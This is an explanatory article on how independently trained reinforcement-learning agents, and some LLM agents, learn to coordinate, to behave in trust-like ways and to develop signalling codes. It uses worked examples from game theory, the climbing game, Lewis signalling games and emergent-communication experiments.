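# Cooperation and trust-like behaviour among independently trained learning agents

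## What independent training and trust-like behaviour mean

A learning agent is a computer program, sometimes controlling a robot, that improves its behaviour through experience. When several agents share an environment, the success of each depends on what the others do. They may learn to coordinate their actions, send useful signals, return favours and rely on one another, even if nobody programmed them to cooperate. Most research on this behaviour is in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that takes many of its problems from game theory. Researchers are particularly interested in agents that learned separately, because agents that share a network or a training history can agree easily. Words such as "cooperation", "trust" and "empathy" come from human life, and most of the field's terms have several meanings that need separate names.

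### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's interaction with its environment as a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the cards in its hand, and uses it to update an internal state, a running summary of what it has observed so far. The agent then chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The environment responds with a new observation, and the loop repeats. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters.

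The score is the reward, a number that the designer's rules assign to events, such as +1 for a point scored or −10 for a collision. The agent's objective is to maximise its total reward over time, and most algorithms give later rewards less weight. The weighted total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29; at γ = 0.5, it counts as 1.25. Discounting matters for cooperation because doing a favour usually reduces an agent's reward now and increases it only later, if at all.

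Because rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, many agents also learn a value estimate: a prediction of the return to expect from a situation, or from a particular action in it. In Q-learning, a standard method that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out, the agent revises its estimate after every step:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

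Here α is the learning rate. If the old estimate is 4, the action earns a reward of 1, the best estimate in the next situation is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 3.6 + 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 4.6. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making actions with higher returns more likely, and actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value estimate together. None of these methods requires the agent to represent other agents.

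### Games with several learners

Researchers usually model several learners in one environment as a Markov game. Du and colleagues define this as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Often each agent observes only part of the state. Unlike in the single-agent case, an agent's reward depends on actions it does not choose.

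The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to have each one run a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Agents trained this way are called independent learners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates an advantage of this approach with ten agents that have five actions each. Together they have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, but each independent learner chooses among only five. The drawback is that the algorithm wrongly assumes a stable environment, since the other agents' policies change as they learn. A move that worked with a clumsy partner may fail once the partner has improved. Independent learners can still do well, at least in some games.

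How hard the learning is, and what it yields, depends a great deal on how the agents' rewards relate. Here is a game of common interest, with the agent's reward first in each cell and the partner's second:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Neither agent can gain at the other's expense. But the game has two solutions, and the payoffs don't favour A over B. A settled way of choosing between them is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) takes the term from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem among alternatives. Driving on the left, for example, sustains itself because a driver who keeps right when everyone else keeps left risks a collision.

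In the prisoner's dilemma, interests partly conflict:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Each agent therefore gains by defecting, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. When the game is repeated, a policy can make its cooperation depend on the partner's past cooperation, which is called reciprocity.

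Experimenters have set animals tasks of both types, but the tasks don't always fit their labels exactly. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a "prisoner's dilemma" by Wood and colleagues in which two rats get one pellet each if neither presses a lever. If only one presses, it gets five pellets and the other gets none, and if both press, neither gets any. This is a weaker dilemma than the one in the table, because a rat whose partner presses gets nothing whether or not it presses too. Two rats that took turns pressing would also average two and a half pellets each per round, more than the one pellet each they would get by never pressing.

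Coordination means agents fitting their actions together when their interests coincide. Cooperation, in the strict sense, means acting for joint benefit when their interests partly conflict. Du and colleagues make the same distinction but call both cooperation, as do many experimenters.

Signalling can occur in either setting. An agent signals when its action carries information that another agent lacks and can use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies a small example, Cat and Dog, with agents built on large language models (LLMs). One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog; her partner Bob does not. Alice can set a light on or off with no effect on the reward, remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong,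 or declines to guess for 0.5. The two share every reward. They earn 10 by using the light if they agree on whether "light on" means cat or dog and Bob guesses accordingly. If Alice has never met Bob, she can't be sure they agree. Let p be the probability that he reads the light as she means it. If he is sure to guess, using the light has an expected reward of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, while removing the wall gives a certain 5, so she should use the light only if p is above 0.75.

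### What "independently trained" can mean

Researchers use "independently trained" in at least three ways, and how remarkable a success is may depend on which one they mean.

In the weakest sense of independent training, separate learners train side by side. Each updates its own policy, but they meet in the same environment thousands of times and adapt to each other. If such a pair coordinates, one can rule out a central controller that picked both actions and, provided the agents had separate networks, a single network playing both parts. Whether the networks were separate is worth checking, because *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists parameter sharing among the techniques that stabilise independent learners. Mutual habit remains a good explanation for the coordination. In the common-interest game above, a pair that stumbles on A earns 10 for it and keeps playing it.

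A harder test brings together agents from separate training runs. Each run begins from different random numbers, so two runs of one program can end in different conventions. Say that one run trains a pair that settles on A, and another trains a pair that settles on B. In self-play, where each agent meets the partner it trained with, every pair scores 10. In cross-play, where an agent from one run meets an agent from the other, they score 0. In games with distinct roles the evaluators try both seatings. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two trained pairs, π₁ and π₂, as

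XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [J(first player from π₁, second from π₂) + J(first player from π₂, second from π₁)]

where J is the expected return. The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score then measures how much the agents owe to conventions private to their own run. With many runs, half of them settled on A and half on B, self-play would average 10 and cross-play about 5.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without prior joint training or agreement on a policy. The parties may usually agree on a learning algorithm in advance. Agents that succeed therefore cannot be relying on a convention they formed with each other beforehand, but the algorithm may have steered every run towards the same solution. The agents may also find common ground only after they meet. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for instance, agents that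 must pick the same card without speaking read each other's attention and converge on a choice during play.

Separate runs usually also share code, which might partly explain why their agents cooperate well. Wolski and colleagues tested this for Other-Play, a training method that stops agents from breaking ties by arbitrary labels, in a cooperative game called Yokai. They trained 22 variants of the program eight times each and discarded the eleven whose agents played poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents from separate runs of the same variant averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. This suggests that shared code mattered little here, but the test covered one method in one game, and a single team wrote all the variants. An agent developed by someone else might not use Other-Play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy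 Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) treats cross-play between different algorithms as a separate measure from cross-play between runs of one algorithm.

In the strictest sense, independently trained systems come from different developers. Hayler and colleagues cite driverless cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve that meet on the road, and programming tools in which agents from several LLM providers work on the same code. If such systems coordinate when they first meet, the explanation can't be a shared training history or a shared program, nor can it be deliberate common design unless the companies agreed on a standard beforehand. Overlapping training data might explain it, since language models learn from many of the same human texts and two of them could both choose the option a person would find obvious. In Cat and Dog, this was not enough. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used "light on"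 to mean cat, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 interpreted it as dog, and each treated its own choice as the natural one. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which LLM agents that wrote their policies as code and refined them by self-play alone achieved the best results to date on two zero-shot benchmarks.

### Trust-like behaviour, trust and empathy

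An agent shows trust-like behaviour when it takes an action that benefits it only if its partner does its part, and takes that action more or less readily depending on evidence about the partner. An experimenter can check both conditions without looking inside the agent. The first condition holds if the payoffs make relying on a partner that does its part better than playing safe, and playing safe better than relying on one that fails. To test the second, the experimenter changes the partner's record or situation and observes whether the agent's reliance changes.

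Alice's use of the light meets the first condition, because it earns 10 if Bob understands and −10 if he guesses wrongly, while the safe choice earns 5. Her behaviour would meet the second if she used the light with partners who had read it correctly before and removed the wall for strangers. An agent that signals to every partner alike fails the second condition, however trusting it may look. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no cooperative move qualifies as trust-like, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Over repeated rounds a cooperative move can qualify, since cooperation now may bring cooperation later.

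Trust between people usually means more than this. A person who trusts a friend has an attitude towards the friend, perhaps an expectation of goodwill, and may feel betrayed if the friend lets her down (philosophers disagree about what the attitude consists of). The attitude and the behaviour can occur separately. She might trust someone she never has occasion to rely on, or lend money to a man she thinks is dishonest because the interest is good. Du and colleagues write that agents need to be able to work out whom they can trust to keep an agreement or reciprocate, and their argument requires only the behavioural sense of trust.

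Empathy also calls for some distinctions. Affective empathy is having a feeling because another has it, not merely detecting or predicting the other's state. Perspective-taking is working out what another perceives, believes or is likely to do. Concern for another is wanting the other to fare well for the other's own sake. Perspective-taking doesn't require concern, since a poker player takes her opponents' perspective in order to win their money. An artificial agent may likewise have a partner model, which is information about its partner's abilities, position or likely actions that it uses to choose its own actions. By itself, this would be at most a simple form of perspective-taking.

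Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of artificial agents on a task that mirrors one they had given to mice. The agents moved about an arena with a barrier down the middle, each with a "nose-poke" spot on its own side, and earned a reward only if both poked within two time steps of each other. The agents shared no network parameters and the researchers updated their networks separately, but the two trained together, so they were independent only in the weakest sense. After training, an agent whose partner was still far from its spot would pause or even step back. When the researchers removed information about the partner from the agents' input, the agents succeeded in substantially fewer trials.

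The behaviour of such an agent is fairly clear. Its poke is rewarded only if the partner pokes too, and it waits or goes ahead depending on where the partner is, so its waiting is a thin but genuine case of trust-like behaviour. The drop in performance shows that the policy uses information about the partner, but not how the network represents that information or whether it includes anything beyond distance, such as the partner's next move. A count of successful pokes cannot show whether the agent feels anything, such as impatience while it waits or relief when the partner arrives, and a complete description of the network might not either.

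## How separate learners coordinate for a shared reward

Two agents that share a reward can settle on a convention even if neither has any information that the other exists. The simplest method that achieves this is independent Q-learning. In a game with only one situation, the Q-learning rule loses its term for the next situation and becomes

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

where Q(a) is the agent's estimate for action a, r is the reward it has just received and α is the learning rate. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of agents that learn this way. The partner's action appears nowhere in the formula and affects the agent only through r.

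### From an accidental match to a convention

Take the common-interest game that pays both agents 10 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Suppose that α is 0.2 and that all estimates start at 0. Each agent usually plays the action with the higher estimate, breaks ties at random and occasionally tries the other action. The first five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Actions (first, second agent) | Reward | First agent's estimates for A, B | Second agent's estimates for A, B |
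|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | B, B | 10 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | B, B | 10 | 0, 3.6 | 0, 3.6 |
| 4 | A, B | 0 | 0, 3.6 | 0, 2.88 |
| 5 | B, B | 10 | 0, 4.88 | 0, 4.30 |

The match in round 2 is luck, but it raises both agents' estimates for B, which makes a second match likely, and each further match raises the estimates again. In round 4 the first agent tries A and earns nothing, so it has no reason to repeat it. After twenty more matches, both estimates for B exceed 9.9. If both agents then happened to try A in the same round, their estimates for A would rise only to 2, and they would go back to B.

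When Claus and Boutilier ran this game 100 times, the agents coordinated quickly, and each of the two conventions emerged in about half the trials. To coordinate, the agents have to act on what they learn. If both kept choosing at random, each would find that A and B are both worth 5 on average and have no reason to prefer either.

### Why good joint actions can look bad

Because the other agents keep learning, Q-learning loses its guarantee of finding the right values. This problem is called non-stationarity, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that it disappears only if the other agents' policies are frozen.

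One agent's exploration adds noise to what the others learn. In round 4 above, the second agent's estimate for B fell although B was still the right choice. The agent could not tell whether its partner was exploring, its partner had made a lasting change of policy, or the reward varied by chance. This problem is more common in larger teams. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the probability that at least one of n agents explores in a round as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is each agent's exploration rate. At ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

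In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, this kind of noise completely hides the best outcome. Both agents receive the payoff shown in the cell. The last column and last row give each action's average payoff against a partner that chooses at random.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | First agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
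| **Second agent's average** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), which gives a reward of 11. But early in training both agents choose more or less at random, and a0 has a low average reward because it is often paired with b1. Only a2 and b2 have positive averages, so the agents move to (a2, b2) and earn 5. If the first agent keeps playing a2, the second soon learns that b1 earns 6. After the second agent switches to b1, the first learns that a1 earns 7. They stay at (a1, b1) because switching to a0 or b0 alone gives −30. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. (a0, b0) is a better Nash equilibrium, but the agents can't reach it from (a1, b1) through a sequence of profitable single moves.

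If the second agent plays b0 with probability p and divides the rest equally between b1 and b2, the first agent earns an average of 26p − 15 from a0 and 5.5 − 5.5p from a2. So a0 is better than a2 only if p is above about 0.65. But the second agent has no reason to play b0 that often until the first plays a0.

Independent learners can escape this trap. When Matignon and colleagues tuned the exploration of ordinary independent Q-learners, the learners found the joint action worth 11 in 16% of 500 trials of the climbing game. The exploration schedule can matter as much as the payoffs. A related "penalty game" has two joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and penalties of −100 for mismatches. Claus and Boutilier thought agents were virtually certain to converge on the safe joint action. Matignon and colleagues confirmed this for agents that stopped exploring quickly, none of which reached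 a joint action worth 10. When exploration decreased much more slowly, agents reached one in nearly 97% of trials.

### Optimistic and lenient updates

An agent may do better to ignore low rewards if they come mostly from its partner's experiments. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, never lowers an estimate. In a one-situation game the update is Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r). If the estimates start low enough, the first agent's estimates in the climbing game end at 11, 7 and 6, and the second's at 11, 7 and 5, so both choose the action worth 11. When several joint actions are equally good, the agents could still choose actions that don't match. To prevent this, a second rule lets an agent change its preferred action only if another has a strictly higher estimate, so both agents keep to the first of the best joint actions they find.

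This optimism fails when rewards are random. If the 7 in the climbing game were a coin toss between 14 and 0, an optimistic agent would record 14 and prefer that cell to the 11. Milder methods reduce this error. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a higher learning rate for results that are better than expected than for results that are worse. Lenient Q-learning starts optimistic about each action and becomes less so with experience. In the version that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the agent ignores a disappointing result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that falls each time the agent updates its estimate for that action. The agent ignores 95% of disappointing results when KT is 3 and about 10% when KT is 0.1.

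Matignon and colleagues compared several methods on the climbing game and recorded how often each found the best joint action:

| Method | Fixed rewards | Some rewards random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

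Recursive FMQ values an action somewhere between its average and its best reward, depending on how often the best reward recurs. It did best, but it works only in games with a single situation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended the climbing game to a larger environment, a grid world in which two firefighters must put out a fire. Lucky random rewards misled agents that stayed lenient, while penalties for failed coordination steered agents that averaged their rewards away from the best joint action. A method that screened out those penalties solved both layouts tested. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added an optimistic bias to policy-gradient learning and found that it helped two agents in a grid world reach the better equilibrium.

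"Optimistic" and "lenient" describe how these updates are calculated. A lenient agent ignores some low rewards without forming an opinion of its partner.

### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Independent learners can also use policy gradients, each shifting its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected return. Suppose the agents in the two-action game play A with probabilities p and q. Their expected reward is 10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)], and its slope with respect to p is 10(2q − 1). The first agent therefore shifts towards A if the second plays A more than half the time, and towards B if the second plays A less often than that. If they start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.55, both shift towards A until they play only A.

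Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that this works much more generally, in any game with a potential function Φ. Whenever one agent in such a game changes its policy alone, its expected return changes by exactly as much as Φ does. If all agents receive the same reward, their common return can serve as Φ. The agents' separate uphill steps then add up to a single uphill step on Φ, so learning at the same time doesn't make them cycle. They reach a point where no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The number of updates this takes grows at most as 1/ε² if the agents know the exact slopes, and as 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from sampled play. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 in the first case and by 64 in the second.

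Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) proved in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* that agents can converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they see the current state and their own rewards but never one another's actions. The approximation error is proportional to the exploration rate.

But a Nash equilibrium may be a poor outcome, such as the 7 in the climbing game. Another example is the average of 5 in the two-action game when the pair plays A and B half the time each, although almost any imbalance would push the pair away from that point. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues raised the chance of a cooperative result by having each agent account for its influence on the others' learning, which requires information that an independent learner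 doesn't have. Some independent methods do guarantee the best outcome. Distributed Q-learning does so in games without randomness, and *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) proves a guarantee for another method in shared-reward games whose transitions may be random.

### Independent learning compared with centralised training

Independent Q-learning produced workable coordination in large teams before deep learning became standard. In one of Matignon and colleagues' simulations, 270 small actuators had to push an object across a surface. After 300 attempts, the independent learners needed about 20 steps, compared with about three for the best policies, and the learners' policies were still unstable.

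The usual alternative today is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use information that no single agent has, but each agent acts on its own observations. In MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the policy-gradient method PPO, a central critic estimates values from the global state. In the independent counterpart, IPPO, each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a central critic didn't make cooperation easier to learn in the climbing game, because the individual policies could not effectively use what the critic had learned.

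No method consistently wins in comparisons from 2026. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained pairs of agents to collect food items, some of which take both agents to lift. Independent Q-learning and MAPPO scored almost the same (0.994 and 0.984), but the independent learners made 65% fewer failed attempts to lift. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, IPPO made 2.708 deliveries per episode and MAPPO only 0.120, but MAPPO did better than IPPO when three agents with limited views collected food. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, while QMIX, a centralised relative of Q-learning, beat independent Q-learning in several. In the board game of *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and earned more in the long run.

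Comparisons like these can depend on details that have little to do with coordination. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, had pairs of predators chase prey on a grid, using either independent Q-learning or a central table that covered all 25 combinations of the pair's actions. Central learners did worse both as predators and as prey. Each still chose its own move by averaging over its partner's possible actions, much as the climbing-game learners did. When the predators instead took the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey 42% sooner on a small grid, but the gain disappeared on a larger grid, where they had usually never tried that action. There, even the program's tie-breaking rule could determine which method did better. A single predator could also catch prey, so the task didn't require teamwork.

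Independent learning still appears competitive, at least on benchmarks like these. Some of its strength may come from symmetry between the agents, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that independent methods do especially well when agents share parameters and have similar roles.

### What coordination requires

In the two-action game, each agent consists of two estimates and a rule for choosing and updating. The pair coordinates even though neither agent represents its partner as an agent. A shared reward and repeated trials are therefore enough for coordination in some games, provided that the agents act on their estimates and explore less as they learn. In the climbing game, agents also need favourable exploration or a biased update to do well. The convention a pair learns may be useless with a partner that learned the opposite one, and agents whose interests conflict can learn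 to defect by the same rule.

Larger networks could learn more about their partners, but many standard tasks don't seem to require it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared networks with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios. Memory was necessary for high returns in only 43% of them. In the rest, an agent could do well without remembering what its partner had done, though it might still respond to where the partner was. Coordination often consisted of matching actions in the same time step, with little sign that one agent was responding to the other's past behaviour. But in a task where a stationary "speaker" sees a goal and must guide a "listener" to it through a narrow message channel, memory improved performance considerably, and the agents' past behaviour helped to predict what their partners did next.

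## How signals between learning agents acquire meaning

When a speaker has to guide a listener to a goal, its messages mean nothing at first. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this problem in 1969. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both earn the same reward if the act suits the state, and nothing if it doesn't. The choice of signal doesn't itself affect the reward.

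A game with two states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2) has two perfect codes. In one, A stands for state 1 and B for state 2, and the other is the reverse. Lewis called these signalling systems. The game also has useless Nash equilibria, in which the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal and the pair succeeds half the time.

### Learning a code from reward

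The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked how little the players need in order to find a code. He used a rule that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev had proposed as a model of how people learn in games. Under this rule, a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. One can picture the rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. In every round the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back, and if they succeeded, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn.

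Let a₁ and b₁ be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and a₂ and b₂ the numbers in its urn for state 2. These four numbers also describe the receiver's urns, because both agents add balls in the same rounds. The first five rounds might go like this:

| Round | State, signal, act | Success? | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ | Chance of success next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
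| Start | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2, A, 2 | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 1, A, 2 | no | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 1, B, 1 | yes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 2, A, 2 | yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 58.7% |
| 5 | 1, B, 1 | yes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 62.5% |

The success in round 1 is luck, but it makes the receiver more likely to respond to A with act 2. In state 1, A now works one time in three, while B works one time in two. The sender therefore tends to use B more often in state 1, and using A for state 2 and B for state 1 reinforce each other. If b₁ and a₂ both reached 99 while the other two numbers stayed at 1, the pair would succeed 98% of the time.

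Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that this isn't just a lucky run. If the two states are equally likely, the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability 1, and each code emerges with probability ½. Part of their proof uses the quantity Q = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂, which is zero when the sender uses A equally often in both states. The chance of success in the next round is

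½ + Q² / (2D), where D = (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂).

After round 5, Q is 1 − 9 = −8 and D is 256, which gives ½ + 64/512 = 62.5%. Once Q differs from zero, the updates on average push it further in the same direction, so the uninformative equilibria are unstable.

On this account, "A means state 2" summarises two tendencies: the sender tends to send A in state 2, and the receiver tends to respond to A with act 2. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, point out that the players may not even know that they are communicating. (Rewards have also taught pigeons to exchange signals.)

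### Why some codes stay partly uninformative

The guarantee depends on the states being equally likely. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that always chooses act 1 succeeds in 90% of rounds. Both signals earn rewards in state 1, so the sender has no reason to reserve one for state 2. Neither signal earns anything in state 2, so the sender's urn for state 2 doesn't change. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that a pair can get stuck like this. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues report in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that the same can happen in a model of evolving populations.

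With three states, agents can also get stuck with an imperfect code, even if the states are equally likely. Suppose the sender uses signal A for both state 1 and state 2, and uses B and C interchangeably for state 3. The receiver responds to A by choosing act 1 or act 2 at random, and to B or C with act 3. The pair always succeeds in state 3 and succeeds half the time in the others, which averages ⅔. If the sender began using B for state 2, the receiver would respond with act 3 and the average would fall to ½. There are enough signals to give each state its own, but neither agent can fix the code alone. Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners could end up with such a code, and Hu and colleagues proved that they can.

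Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, ran 1,000 simulations of urn learners, each lasting a million rounds. The final success rate was below 80% in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Even these runs did better than chance. The basic rule never removes a ball, so early partial successes influence the agents permanently. When the agents instead added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, the share of eight-state runs that came close to perfect signalling rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Gradually discounting old rewards also helped.

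Memory also matters for LLM agents. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) had such agents play a Lewis game with eight objects. It reports that with eight messages available, the number of messages could not by itself predict whether the agents would coordinate, because how they stored what they had learned also made a difference. These agents already know a good deal about the objects, so they only have to agree on what the signals stand for.

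### How neural networks learn to signal

Neural networks can learn to signal about inputs as complex as images, but reward alone may give a sender very little to learn from. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a small game. Sender and receiver each see a random digit, 0 or 1. The sender transmits one bit, and the receiver picks one of two actions. Depending on both digits, one action earns +1 and the other −1. Until the receiver responds usefully to the message, both messages earn the sender 0 on average, whatever digit it sees. The receiver has no reason to respond until the messages carry information.

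Foerster and colleagues compared two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent learns to choose messages the same way it learns to choose actions, by Q-learning from reward. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender's output feeds directly into the receiver's network during training, as a continuous number. The training algorithm can then calculate a gradient, which is how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error, and use it to adjust the sender. The gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did, so it doesn't average out to zero as the rewards do. After training, the agents exchange only discrete messages.

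The researchers tested both methods, RIAL and DIAL, on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only through a light switch. The prisoners win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three agents, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, whether or not the agents shared a network. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

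DIAL agents act separately after training, but they are not independent learners, even in the weakest sense. The sender's updates depend on the internals of the receiver's network, so during training the two are effectively parts of one larger network.

Gradients don't always solve the problem, either. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained two simulated robot arms to move a bar to one of four targets. Only one arm could see the target, and the other could not sense the bar's position. An arm could send one of four symbols at each decision. Average success over 25 runs was as follows:

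| How the sender got its code | Success |
|---|---|
| No messages | 0.494 |
| Learned, with gradients through the channel | 0.562 |
| Learned by RIAL | 0.691 |
| Learned with gradients, starting from a receiver trained on a hand-written code | 0.857 |
| Hand-written by the researchers | 0.936 |

The hand-written code shows that four symbols were enough, but the gradient-trained agents did not do significantly better than silent ones. They improved greatly when the receiver could already interpret the signals. Inherited motor skills and twice as much training may explain part of that gain, but the result still suggests that the main difficulty is discovering a code rather than representing or keeping one.

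Some tasks need no code. Two simulated humanoids carrying an object by fixed handles succeeded 99.9% of the time without sending messages, since each could sense the other's movements through its own body. In a third task, an aerial observer saw which of four sectors held a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. Gradient-trained codes worked well here. They carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction in which to steer, so neither a description ("the goal is there") nor an instruction ("turn this way") would translate them fully. Success fell from 0.980 in self-play, between partners trained together, to 0.144 in cross-play, between partners trained separately, and relabelling the symbols recovered less than a quarter of the difference.

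### Testing whether a message matters

In a Lewis game, a receiver that succeeds more often than it would by always making the best guess must be using the signals. In richer environments agents may do well without signals, so researchers first have to establish whether the agents use their messages at all, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change what the receiver does.

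Lowe and colleagues tested whether an agent's messages can carry information about its actions without influencing the agent that receives them. Pairs of agents exchanged free messages before playing games with two, four or eight actions each. When the payoffs stayed the same, the agents never learned to communicate. When the payoffs changed at random every round, an agent's message began to predict its next action. In the two-action games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery, throughout training, it was still 0.198, even though the messages could not have influenced the other agent.

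This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so features learned for acting also affected what it sent. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the figure dropped to 0.028.

Their test for listening is an intervention. The researchers take a trained receiver in one particular situation, hold everything else it observes fixed, and substitute each possible message in turn. They record the probability of each action a after each message m, weight the messages by how likely the sender is to send them, and calculate

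Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

which they average over many situations and call the causal influence of communication. Say that two messages are equally likely, and that the receiver takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after one of them and 0.1 after the other. The influence is then about 0.53 bits. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is zero. The calculation has to hold the situation fixed, because a receiver may respond to the same message with action 1 under some payoffs and action 2 under others. Averaged over all payoffs, its actions could look unrelated to the messages.

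Changing the message had almost no effect in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The messages were redundant because the payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action about as well. Switching off the channel after training would have been a less reliable test, since a network may perform worse just because its input is unfamiliar.

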